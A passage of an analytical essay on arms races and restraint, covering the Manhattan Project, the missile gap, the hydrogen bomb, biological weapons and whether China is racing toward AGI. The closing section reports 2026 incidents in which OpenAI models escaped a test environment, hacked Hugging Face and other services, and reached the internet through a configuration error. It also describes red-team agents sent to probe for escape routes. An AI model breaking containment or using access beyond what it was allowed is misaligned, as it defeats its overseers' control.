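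The American monopoly on nuclear weapons probably also made Stalin more cautious. He had previously refused to support an invasion of South Korea, but he approved it in the spring of 1950. According to Soviet records, he told the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung that the Americans were now less likely to interfere, partly because the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

Stalin might have used a nuclear monopoly more aggressively than the United States did. The Harmon committee's main doubt about an atomic attack was that it would leave the Soviet army free to march across Europe. With a monopoly, Stalin would have had both the bomb and that army. There is also no reason to think he would have shared Truman's horror at killing civilians, given how many of his own he had starved, deported or shot. So *L*, the harm of a rival's domination, could have been enormous, and an American who supported the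 bomb project for that reason had a serious argument, whatever she thought of Hiroshima.

That argument justifies having the weapon in time to deny a rival sole possession of it. Getting it four years before the Soviet Union was one way to do that, and nobody in 1945 could be sure how much delay would have been safe. The argument is a much weaker justification for the 31,000 warheads the United States had in 1967. France, which faced the same Soviet army from much closer, has relied since the 1960s on a few hundred at most. French strategists reasoned that France could deter the Soviet Union without matching its arsenal, as long as it could do more damage than conquering France would be worth.

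## Did states judge correctly whether their rivals were racing?

The American project began out of fear of a German bomb. That fear rested on step 4 of the dominance argument, that rivals will not hold back, which was false in this case. In 1942, before the Americans had a working reactor, Germany gave up on building a bomb for use in the war.

### The German bomb

The scientists who feared a German bomb had good reasons. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had done the experiments that revealed nuclear fission. According to the New York Review of Books, the Allies also had evidence of German interest in heavy water, which some reactors need. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had drafted with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933. They told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped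 selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

This information was correct, but it was consistent with either a modest research project or a crash programme. The German army ran the research until early 1942, when it concluded that the physicists could not produce a weapon in time and gave up its leading role. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, questioned Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, report that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and that Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. They credit Hitler with the decision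 not to pursue a bomb. Speer's memoirs suggest that he and the physicists made that decision together, while Hitler took little interest. Work on a reactor continued, with roughly a thousandth of the American budget.

Historians still argue over whether the German physicists wanted a bomb. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* supports the view that they wanted only a reactor, and treats their secretly recorded remarks after Hiroshima as evidence of reluctance. Jeremy Bernstein and David Cassidy think the interned scientists invented a self-serving story to explain their failure. They also note that until Hiroshima the Germans had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. So the Germans underestimated the Allied program, and the Allies overestimated the German one.

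British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany was not building a bomb. Groves, the head of America's Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof and sent a team of scientists and soldiers into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg, in November 1944, they found the papers of von Weizsäcker, whom Einstein had named. These showed that the Germans did not have a working reactor, let alone a bomb.

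The project continued anyway. It used about 0.4 per cent of American output that year, and the war with Japan was not over. One scientist at Los Alamos, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, left on moral grounds. He had come from Britain in early 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) quotes his recollection that he soon saw his fear of a German bomb was "ungrounded", because the Americans needed an enormous effort even with their resources intact, and Hitler was losing the war.

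In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left the project before Christmas. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, no other scientist quit for moral reasons.

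Rotblat wrote four decades later that the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. That seems fair, since a German monopoly would have been a catastrophe and nobody could rule it out. The decision to continue in late 1944 is harder to defend on the same grounds. Anyone who still favoured the bomb needed a different argument, about Japan or the Soviet Union, and that argument deserved just as much scrutiny. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

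### The missile gap

Fifteen years later, Americans made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. With that many, it might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

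By the autumn of 1961 the United States had about forty ICBMs, and satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Soviets had four, all at Plesetsk. The intelligence estimate of September 1961, since declassified, gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, so by either figure the gap was in America's favour.

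Many people benefited from the higher predictions. The Air Force used them to ask for more bombers and missiles, which aircraft companies hoped to build. John Kennedy used them against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them too, boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, because a country with hardly any missiles gains from seeming to have hundreds. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower figures, but officials paid them little attention. (Those services competed with the Air Force for money, so their scepticism was convenient as well.)

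Ellsberg didn't think he was selling anything. He had written a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944. In his first summer at RAND he worked seventy-hour weeks, and he declined to join its generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live to collect it. By his account, access to secret estimates made the analysts more confident, because they assumed that outsiders who disagreed hadn't seen the evidence.

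Ellsberg also took the figure of four missiles as evidence against the assumption behind his work, that Soviet leaders were bent on conquest as Hitler had been. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the four years after its first test, the only period when they might have given it a disarming first strike, but it chose not to. His inference is reasonable but incomplete. The early Soviet missile was so clumsy and expensive that its engineers preferred to wait for a better one, so Khrushchev may mainly have been postponing a race.

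As in 1944, correcting the estimate did not stop the programme. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no missile gap, and the White House promptly disowned the remark. Kennedy then sped up missile production, and within six years the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs.

### When the rival was faster than expected

People who warn against false alarms tend to collect examples of them. Belfield and Ruhl acknowledge that sprinting to beat a rival is not always a mistake, and American governments have also worried too little about their rivals at times.

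In July 1949 the CIA repeated the American forecast that the first Soviet atomic test would come in 1953, and gave the middle of 1950 as the earliest possible date. The test came eight weeks later. An American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from it on 3 September, but one office of the CIA was still circulating the old estimate on 20 September. President Harry Truman announced the test three days later.

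The analysts had not known how much Soviet spies had learned. Groves had thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, but it had captured a large supply in Germany and was mining more in the countries it occupied. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who directed American war research, had made a better estimate in September 1944, when they told the government that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

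As a result of this error, Truman had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer had advised against it. On 31 January 1950, Truman met three advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice. Soviet physicists had been working on the weapon since 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, who later became a dissident, wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have proceeded whatever the United States did, and step 4 holds in its strong form here.

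McNamara also underestimated the Soviet Union in 1965, when he said that its leaders had concluded they had lost the contest in numbers and were not seeking to compete. By about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared past predictions with what happened and showed that American estimates of Soviet ICBMs had usually been too low since 1962. Western intelligence also missed most of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

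Western governments misjudged Iraq twice, and the first mistake contributed to the second. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large nuclear weapons programme that Western intelligence agencies had mostly overlooked. In 2003, officials who remembered that surprise were more willing to believe that Iraq still had weapons programmes, though it had abandoned them by then.

The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show whether states more often wrongly believed a rival was racing or wrongly believed it was not. But in many of them, states had better evidence of what a rival could do than of what it intended. Germany could have tried to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union could have built hundreds of missiles by 1961. Analysts inferred intentions from their general opinion of the enemy, and sometimes from their opinion of themselves.

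### How a false belief becomes true

A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may cause one. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the two countries were working on a bomb. His letter and reports from spies helped persuade Stalin to start a small atomic project. The Americans had stopped publishing to keep their results from Germany. Belfield and Ruhl add that without the American effort, the Soviet Union would have had no secrets to steal and would have taken longer to build its own bomb.

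This is the security dilemma. One government sees an ambiguous sign that its rival is racing and speeds up as a precaution. The rival sees the first government speeding up but not why, so it has to plan for the worst and speeds up too. The first government treats this response as proof that its suspicion was right. By then the rival is racing, and nobody can easily show that it would otherwise have stayed out.

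The effect on the dominance argument is easiest to see with numbers, again invented. Suppose that a rival which races will come to dominate with a probability of 60 per cent if we hold back and 30 per cent if we race too. If it does not race, it will not dominate. Three cases then give very different values of *d*, the amount by which advancing lowers the chance of domination:

| Chance that the rival races | Danger if we hold back | Danger if we race | *d* |
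|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent either way | 60 per cent | 30 per cent | 0.30 |
| 20 per cent either way | 12 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.06 |
| 20 per cent if we hold back, 80 if we race | 12 per cent | 24 per cent | −0.12 |

In the last row, racing doubles the danger it was meant to reduce. With these figures, racing increases the danger whenever it more than doubles the chance that the rival races. That cannot happen if the rival is already more likely than not to race, so a government that is fairly sure its rival will race has little to fear from provoking it, and the dilemma matters most when the rival is undecided.

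In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) thinks China may have been undecided about AI. She argues that Chinese leaders also hear American executives telling Washington that whoever leads in AI will rule, and that if they believe it, they have to catch up or stop the leader. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect".

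However, the chip fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips well before the American controls. The controls may have made that effort more urgent.

### Is China racing?

The claim that China is racing usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or the superintelligence that might follow. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

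He set out some of his evidence with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders want AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports. They have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

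"When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is about the American companies that promoted the race story. One of the four, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, summarised its findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition to argue against restrictions on facial recognition in 2018. Opponents of a Californian safety bill also cited Chinese competition in 2024, on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action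 Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

The history of the missile gap makes this pattern worrying, but it does not show that the claim is false. An arms manufacturer can profit from a real threat. What China is doing has to be settled from Chinese evidence, and on that Transformer offers several points:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about getting industries to use AI.
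- The government has not tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, as a state-led project on the American model would probably require.
- Several leading Chinese scientists think true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they see less point in simply training ever larger language models.
- Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

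The comparison of spending is weaker than it looks because Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba, a much larger one, announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a beginning and the aim was superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want AGI. So some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI, whether or not their government is.

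The official language is ambiguous too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Americans usually translate this as "artificial general intelligence", but Transformer points out that it more directly means "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool for many industries. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it. The wording is cautious, but a national plan now mentions a goal that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had said was not a national target.

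The best-known official document on the other side is the 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this passage as an example of official support for a race. The commissioners wanted long government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who was then an adviser to Alexander Karp of Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The recommendation is about what the United States should do and is not evidence of a Chinese programme.

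Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones, which is better evidence for proponents. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes them as "doggedly in pursuit" and expects them to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough that American technology shares fell sharply. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes, however, that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress and that analysts could have predicted the model's performance from existing trends.

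Much of this disagreement comes from confusing a race to superintelligence with competition in AI more broadly. China may not be trying to reach superintelligence first, but it is plainly not holding back on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, says Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into physical machines. If Ding is right that power comes from spreading a technology through an economy, that contest may matter more. But a country does not win it by waiving safety tests on its most powerful models, and the moral objection to waiving those tests is usually the one people want the Chinese threat to override.

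The evidence that China is not sprinting therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it is, but it has limits. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the newspaper article and the 2026 paper, Liu's summary draws on that paper, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work, so the four sources are not independent. They also depend mostly on public documents, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips.

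### What would show that a rival is racing?

The Manhattan Project gives a rough idea of what to look for, because it was a real sprint and people later documented it thoroughly.

| Sign | United States, 1940–45 | China, by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.4 per cent of national output in the peak year | Heavy investment, spread over chips, data centres and industrial uses |
| Key materials | The government bought up uranium | No central control of computing power |
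| Publication | Physicists stopped publishing on fission | Leading companies still release models for anyone to download |
| People | Officials censored letters and restricted travel | Officials reportedly told some AI leaders in 2025 to avoid visiting America |
| Orders from the top | Roosevelt approved the project in secret | Public plans stress adoption |

For China, 0.4 per cent of output would be roughly $80 billion a year. Spending that much on chips and data centres would prove little by itself, since a government that wanted only better factories and hospitals might do the same. Spending it on one closed project would be hard to explain unless China were racing. The best signs are things a country would be unlikely to do otherwise. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their models, their best researchers stopped publishing, and the state began taking chips away from commercial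 users, an observer should become much more worried. Any one of those changes alone could have an ordinary explanation. For example, a company might stop giving its models away because it wanted to charge for them.

AI is harder to monitor than missiles were, because satellites could photograph launch pads but can't show how capable a model is. Belfield and Ruhl cite a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country could fake progress fairly easily, and so lead others to chase abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev similarly exaggerated Soviet progress on rockets. But training the largest models takes huge amounts of electricity and many thousands of chips. A secret project at the frontier would need new data centers, which satellites can see, or would have to take over existing ones, whose customers would notice.

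A correct judgement may not stay correct for long, as McNamara found. China's leaders could change their minds, perhaps because of something the United States does. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a government that kept watching would probably have some warning of a change. It would have much less warning if the Chinese government took over computing power that Chinese companies already own.

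## What happened when governments or firms held back?

According to step 3 of the dominance argument, a society that holds back on moral grounds falls behind and loses the power to act on its morals. That happened to the Moriori, who had renounced all killing. Governments that hesitate over a new technology usually risk much less, because they intend to give up only one weapon.

### The hydrogen bomb

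After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and several allies in science and politics urged the American government to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, or fission. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion in hydrogen, and designers can make it as large as they like by adding fuel. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed many of these weapons, described the debate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). Teller's side argued that forgoing the bomb would at best mean choosing to become a second-class power and at worst mean surrender, and that building it was morally no different from building any other weapon.

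The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with Robert Oppenheimer in the chair, and all eight opposed the programme. They supported other work on nuclear weapons, and in the same report they recommended that the government look into making more uranium and plutonium and that it develop atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

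They disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", because the weapon had no upper limit and anyone who used it would be deciding to slaughter civilians on a vast scale. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language but proposed a weaker commitment. They called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", and they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. Even without inspectors, they thought, the United States would probably detect a test by a country that broke its word. (The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer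 that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.)

Three of the five commissioners also opposed the crash programme. President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, so nobody can observe what the United States would have lost by holding back. York tried to estimate this from the dates of later tests.

| Date | Country | Energy | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
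| 1 November 1952 | United States ("Mike") | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, far too bulky for an aircraft |
| November 1952 | United States ("King") | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | About 400 kilotons | Fission bomb with some fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States ("Bravo") | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that engineers could adapt for aircraft |
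| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

The Soviet Union was three years behind. People who count from Mike to the Soviet test of August 1953 get nine months, but the 1953 bomb was a different and much smaller kind of weapon.

York imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored its example. The Americans would have noticed the 1953 Soviet test and started a crash programme, with better computers than they had in 1950. He thought they would have tested something like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its hydrogen bomb in November 1955, with the United States at most five months behind. Both countries would then have needed much longer to build such bombs in quantity, and the United States had far more capacity to do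 so. York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because its scientists would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed.

The committee's figures help explain why fission bombs could have filled the gap. Because an explosion spreads in three dimensions and a city covers only two, the area a bomb devastates grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy. The committee expected a hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. Mike was 20 times as powerful as King, and 20 to the power of ⅔ is about 7.4, so seven or eight bombs like King could have destroyed as much as one like Mike. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads of all kinds and the Soviet Union about 200.

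Andrei Sakharov, who made the key contribution to the Soviet bomb of 1955 according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, thought Stalin would have pressed on whatever the Americans did. York also assumes that the Soviet Union would have pressed on, but he argues that it would have gained very little. Sakharov's judgement also applies best to Stalin, who died in March 1953, a year before Soviet physicists found the design they used in 1955. York saw some chance, well short of even, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev could have agreed to leave the weapon alone if it had still been only an idea when they came to power. He thought so large a benefit justified a small risk.

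York leaves domestic politics out of his calculation. A president who had renounced the bomb would have had to defend that choice to Congress throughout the Korean War. A Soviet hydrogen bomb that the United States could not match, even for five months, might also have badly frightened American allies. The Soviet Union may have learned less from the Mike test than York supposed. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to test for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

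The scientists' moral objection was also less firm than it sounded. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, excerpted in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee's opposition could not have been "unqualified and permanent". Questioned by the government's lawyer, he agreed that he had signed a statement that a super bomb should never be produced. He also said that the tone of the report would have been different if the committee had known what it knew by early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to make the bomb work. The workable design had apparently weakened the scientists' objection, even though they had presented it as an objection to slaughter.

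### The Baruch Plan

Three years before Fermi and Rabi proposed their pledge, the United States had tried to negotiate a far more ambitious agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, told the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work in every country. The authority would send inspectors anywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls.

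The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had the only atomic bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to disarm first and then trust Stalin to end a crash programme that was already ten months old. In December a United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

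Waqar Zaidi, a historian of science, and Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), looking for lessons about other dangerous technologies. They found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when people are frightened enough, but that the support can be shallow and cynical. Some American officials backed the plan because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it. Secrecy made matters worse, since few people in the debate knew how many bombs existed or how soon another country might build one. Zaidi and Dafoe think policymakers seemed to be muddling through more than following a grand strategy.

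The Baruch Plan's failure fits the claim that rivals will not hold back, at least when the rival is Stalin. It is poor evidence that countries suffer for holding back, because the United States did not hold back. It kept building atomic bombs and exploded two at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War, without asking for anything in return. He soon had the stocks destroyed. Jonathan Tucker reconstructed the decision in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them, and that perfecting them would teach poorer countries to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.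 Public disgust at chemical warfare in Vietnam also contributed to the decision. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would never use germs, and would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used them on Americans.

The biological weapons Nixon gave up had military value. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across a very large area, although soldiers distrusted weapons that depended on the wind and took days to work.

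In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but they never agreed on an inspection system. Within about two years the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox for the armed forces. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but did not grasp its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

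The Soviet Union secretly raced ahead with biological weapons for almost twenty years while its rival held back, but it is hard to find anything it gained by doing so. The Soviet government denied having the weapons, so its diplomats could not use them as a threat in any dispute. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history of the programme, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, found little about how Soviet commanders meant to use the weapons. The best-documented victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died after anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979.

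The Soviet germ weapons programme may have posed a serious danger that went unseen because there was no world war. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had prepared smallpox and plague for delivery by long-range missile. If he was right, many millions of Americans might have died in a war from diseases their doctors were not expecting. The failure of American intelligence to notice the programme was more dangerous than Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, because American germs could not have stopped such an attack. The country's protection lay in vaccines and the threat of nuclear retaliation, and Nixon's decision left it free to keep both.

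In *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek explained the cheating by saying that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI may have encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false reports of secret American work on biological weapons. Inspections might have exposed Biopreparat, and might also have convinced the Soviet Union that Nixon meant what he said.

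### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the usual example of a whole country abandoning an effective weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and armies using them helped to unite the country by about 1600. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then gave up firearms. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1868, licensed the gunsmiths and ordered fewer guns, and the samurai returned to the sword, which they considered more honourable than a weapon any farmer could learn to use. Perrin, a professor of English, wrote the book during the nuclear arms race and wanted to show readers that people could choose to give up a weapon.

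Historians of Japan, among them Conrad Totman, have doubted much of this account. Demand for guns fell mainly because the wars had ended. Lords still kept guns in their castles, and samurai still studied gunnery. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that farmers owned many guns, which they used mostly to protect crops from boars and deer, and that officials were usually content to license them.

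Japan largely gave up improving its guns. In 1850 most of them were still matchlocks, fired with a piece of burning cord, as in 1600. The country could do this because the shogun controlled the lords, who might otherwise have competed with one another, and because the sea and a strict limit on foreign contact kept outsiders away. In Schmookler's terms, the lords were tribes with an authority above them and almost no contact with anyone else. Commodore Perry's arrival in 1853 ended that isolation. Japan had to sign treaties that fixed its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts, and it did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911.

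Standing still in technology did Japan very little harm for two centuries, which were among the most peaceful in its history, but a good deal over the next sixty years. Falling behind in guns caused only part of that later harm, since Japan had also missed steam engines, ironworks and most of the science behind them.

### What successful restraint has in common

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people underestimate how often societies decline a technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) she lists human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population), nuclear power and new recreational drugs. People could have developed all of these faster, and some of the restraint had serious downsides. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus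 from the 1970s until the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about half a million people a year.

Editing the genes of human embryos may be the most telling example of restraint. A country that learned to do it well might hope to gain an advantage over others, and no worldwide treaty forbids it, yet hardly anyone has tried. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. China restricted the practice without any deal with the United States to do the same.

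Biologists have also paused research. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, and they largely complied. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed on precautions, and most of the work resumed under safety rules. The pause lasted less than a year and did no visible harm to the position of American companies, which went on to dominate the new biotechnology industry.

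| Case | Military value | Substitute | Could others check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | High | Large fission bombs | Tests yes, research no | Both rivals built it |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | Hardly | The United States stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Better guns in Japan | High in war, low in a long peace | Existing guns | The shogun could | Little progress until 1853 |
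| DNA experiments, 1974 | Unclear | Safer experiments | Hardly | A short pause, then rules |
| Human cloning | None | Other ways to have children | Partly | No confirmed attempt has produced a child |

Cases where everyone held back mostly involve things that armies did not want. Grace herself wonders in passing whether states restrained their nuclear, biological and chemical weapons partly because the weapons were not useful. A list of abandoned technologies will always include many that few people badly wanted, so it cannot show that states would be as willing to give up one that promised victory. Having a substitute seems to matter more to the country that holds back. Nixon could ignore the risk of Soviet biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons, and Oppenheimer's committee made the same argument about the hydrogen bomb.

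Verification affects whether a rival also holds back, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a promise can fail without it. Moral stigma is harder to assess. It has worked well on scientists who want the respect of colleagues abroad, as with cloning, but it did not stop the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, whose staff worked in secret to defend their country against what they believed was a similar secret American program.

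A defender of the dominance argument could also point to Ukraine, which gave up some 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads left over from the Soviet Union in return for written assurances in 1994. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine had never been able to launch the missiles by itself, and it would have lost the Western support it needed if it had kept them. But it had no substitute for them and no ally bound to defend it, and it is the closest modern example of a rival punishing restraint. South Africa dismantled six atomic bombs around 1990, when the threats that had led it to build them were disappearing, and suffered no harm as a result.

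### AI companies in 2026

By these criteria, AI is hard to hold back. Governments expect it to have great military value and see no substitute for it, and outsiders can't easily check what a laboratory is doing. Even so, the two best-known American AI companies held back several times in 2026.

OpenAI first held back because of an accident. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and its behaviour is adjusted according to its score on each attempt. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company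 said in a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In its own post, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still felt the pressure of the race and spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

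A second pause began in September, after an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. From then on, it barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

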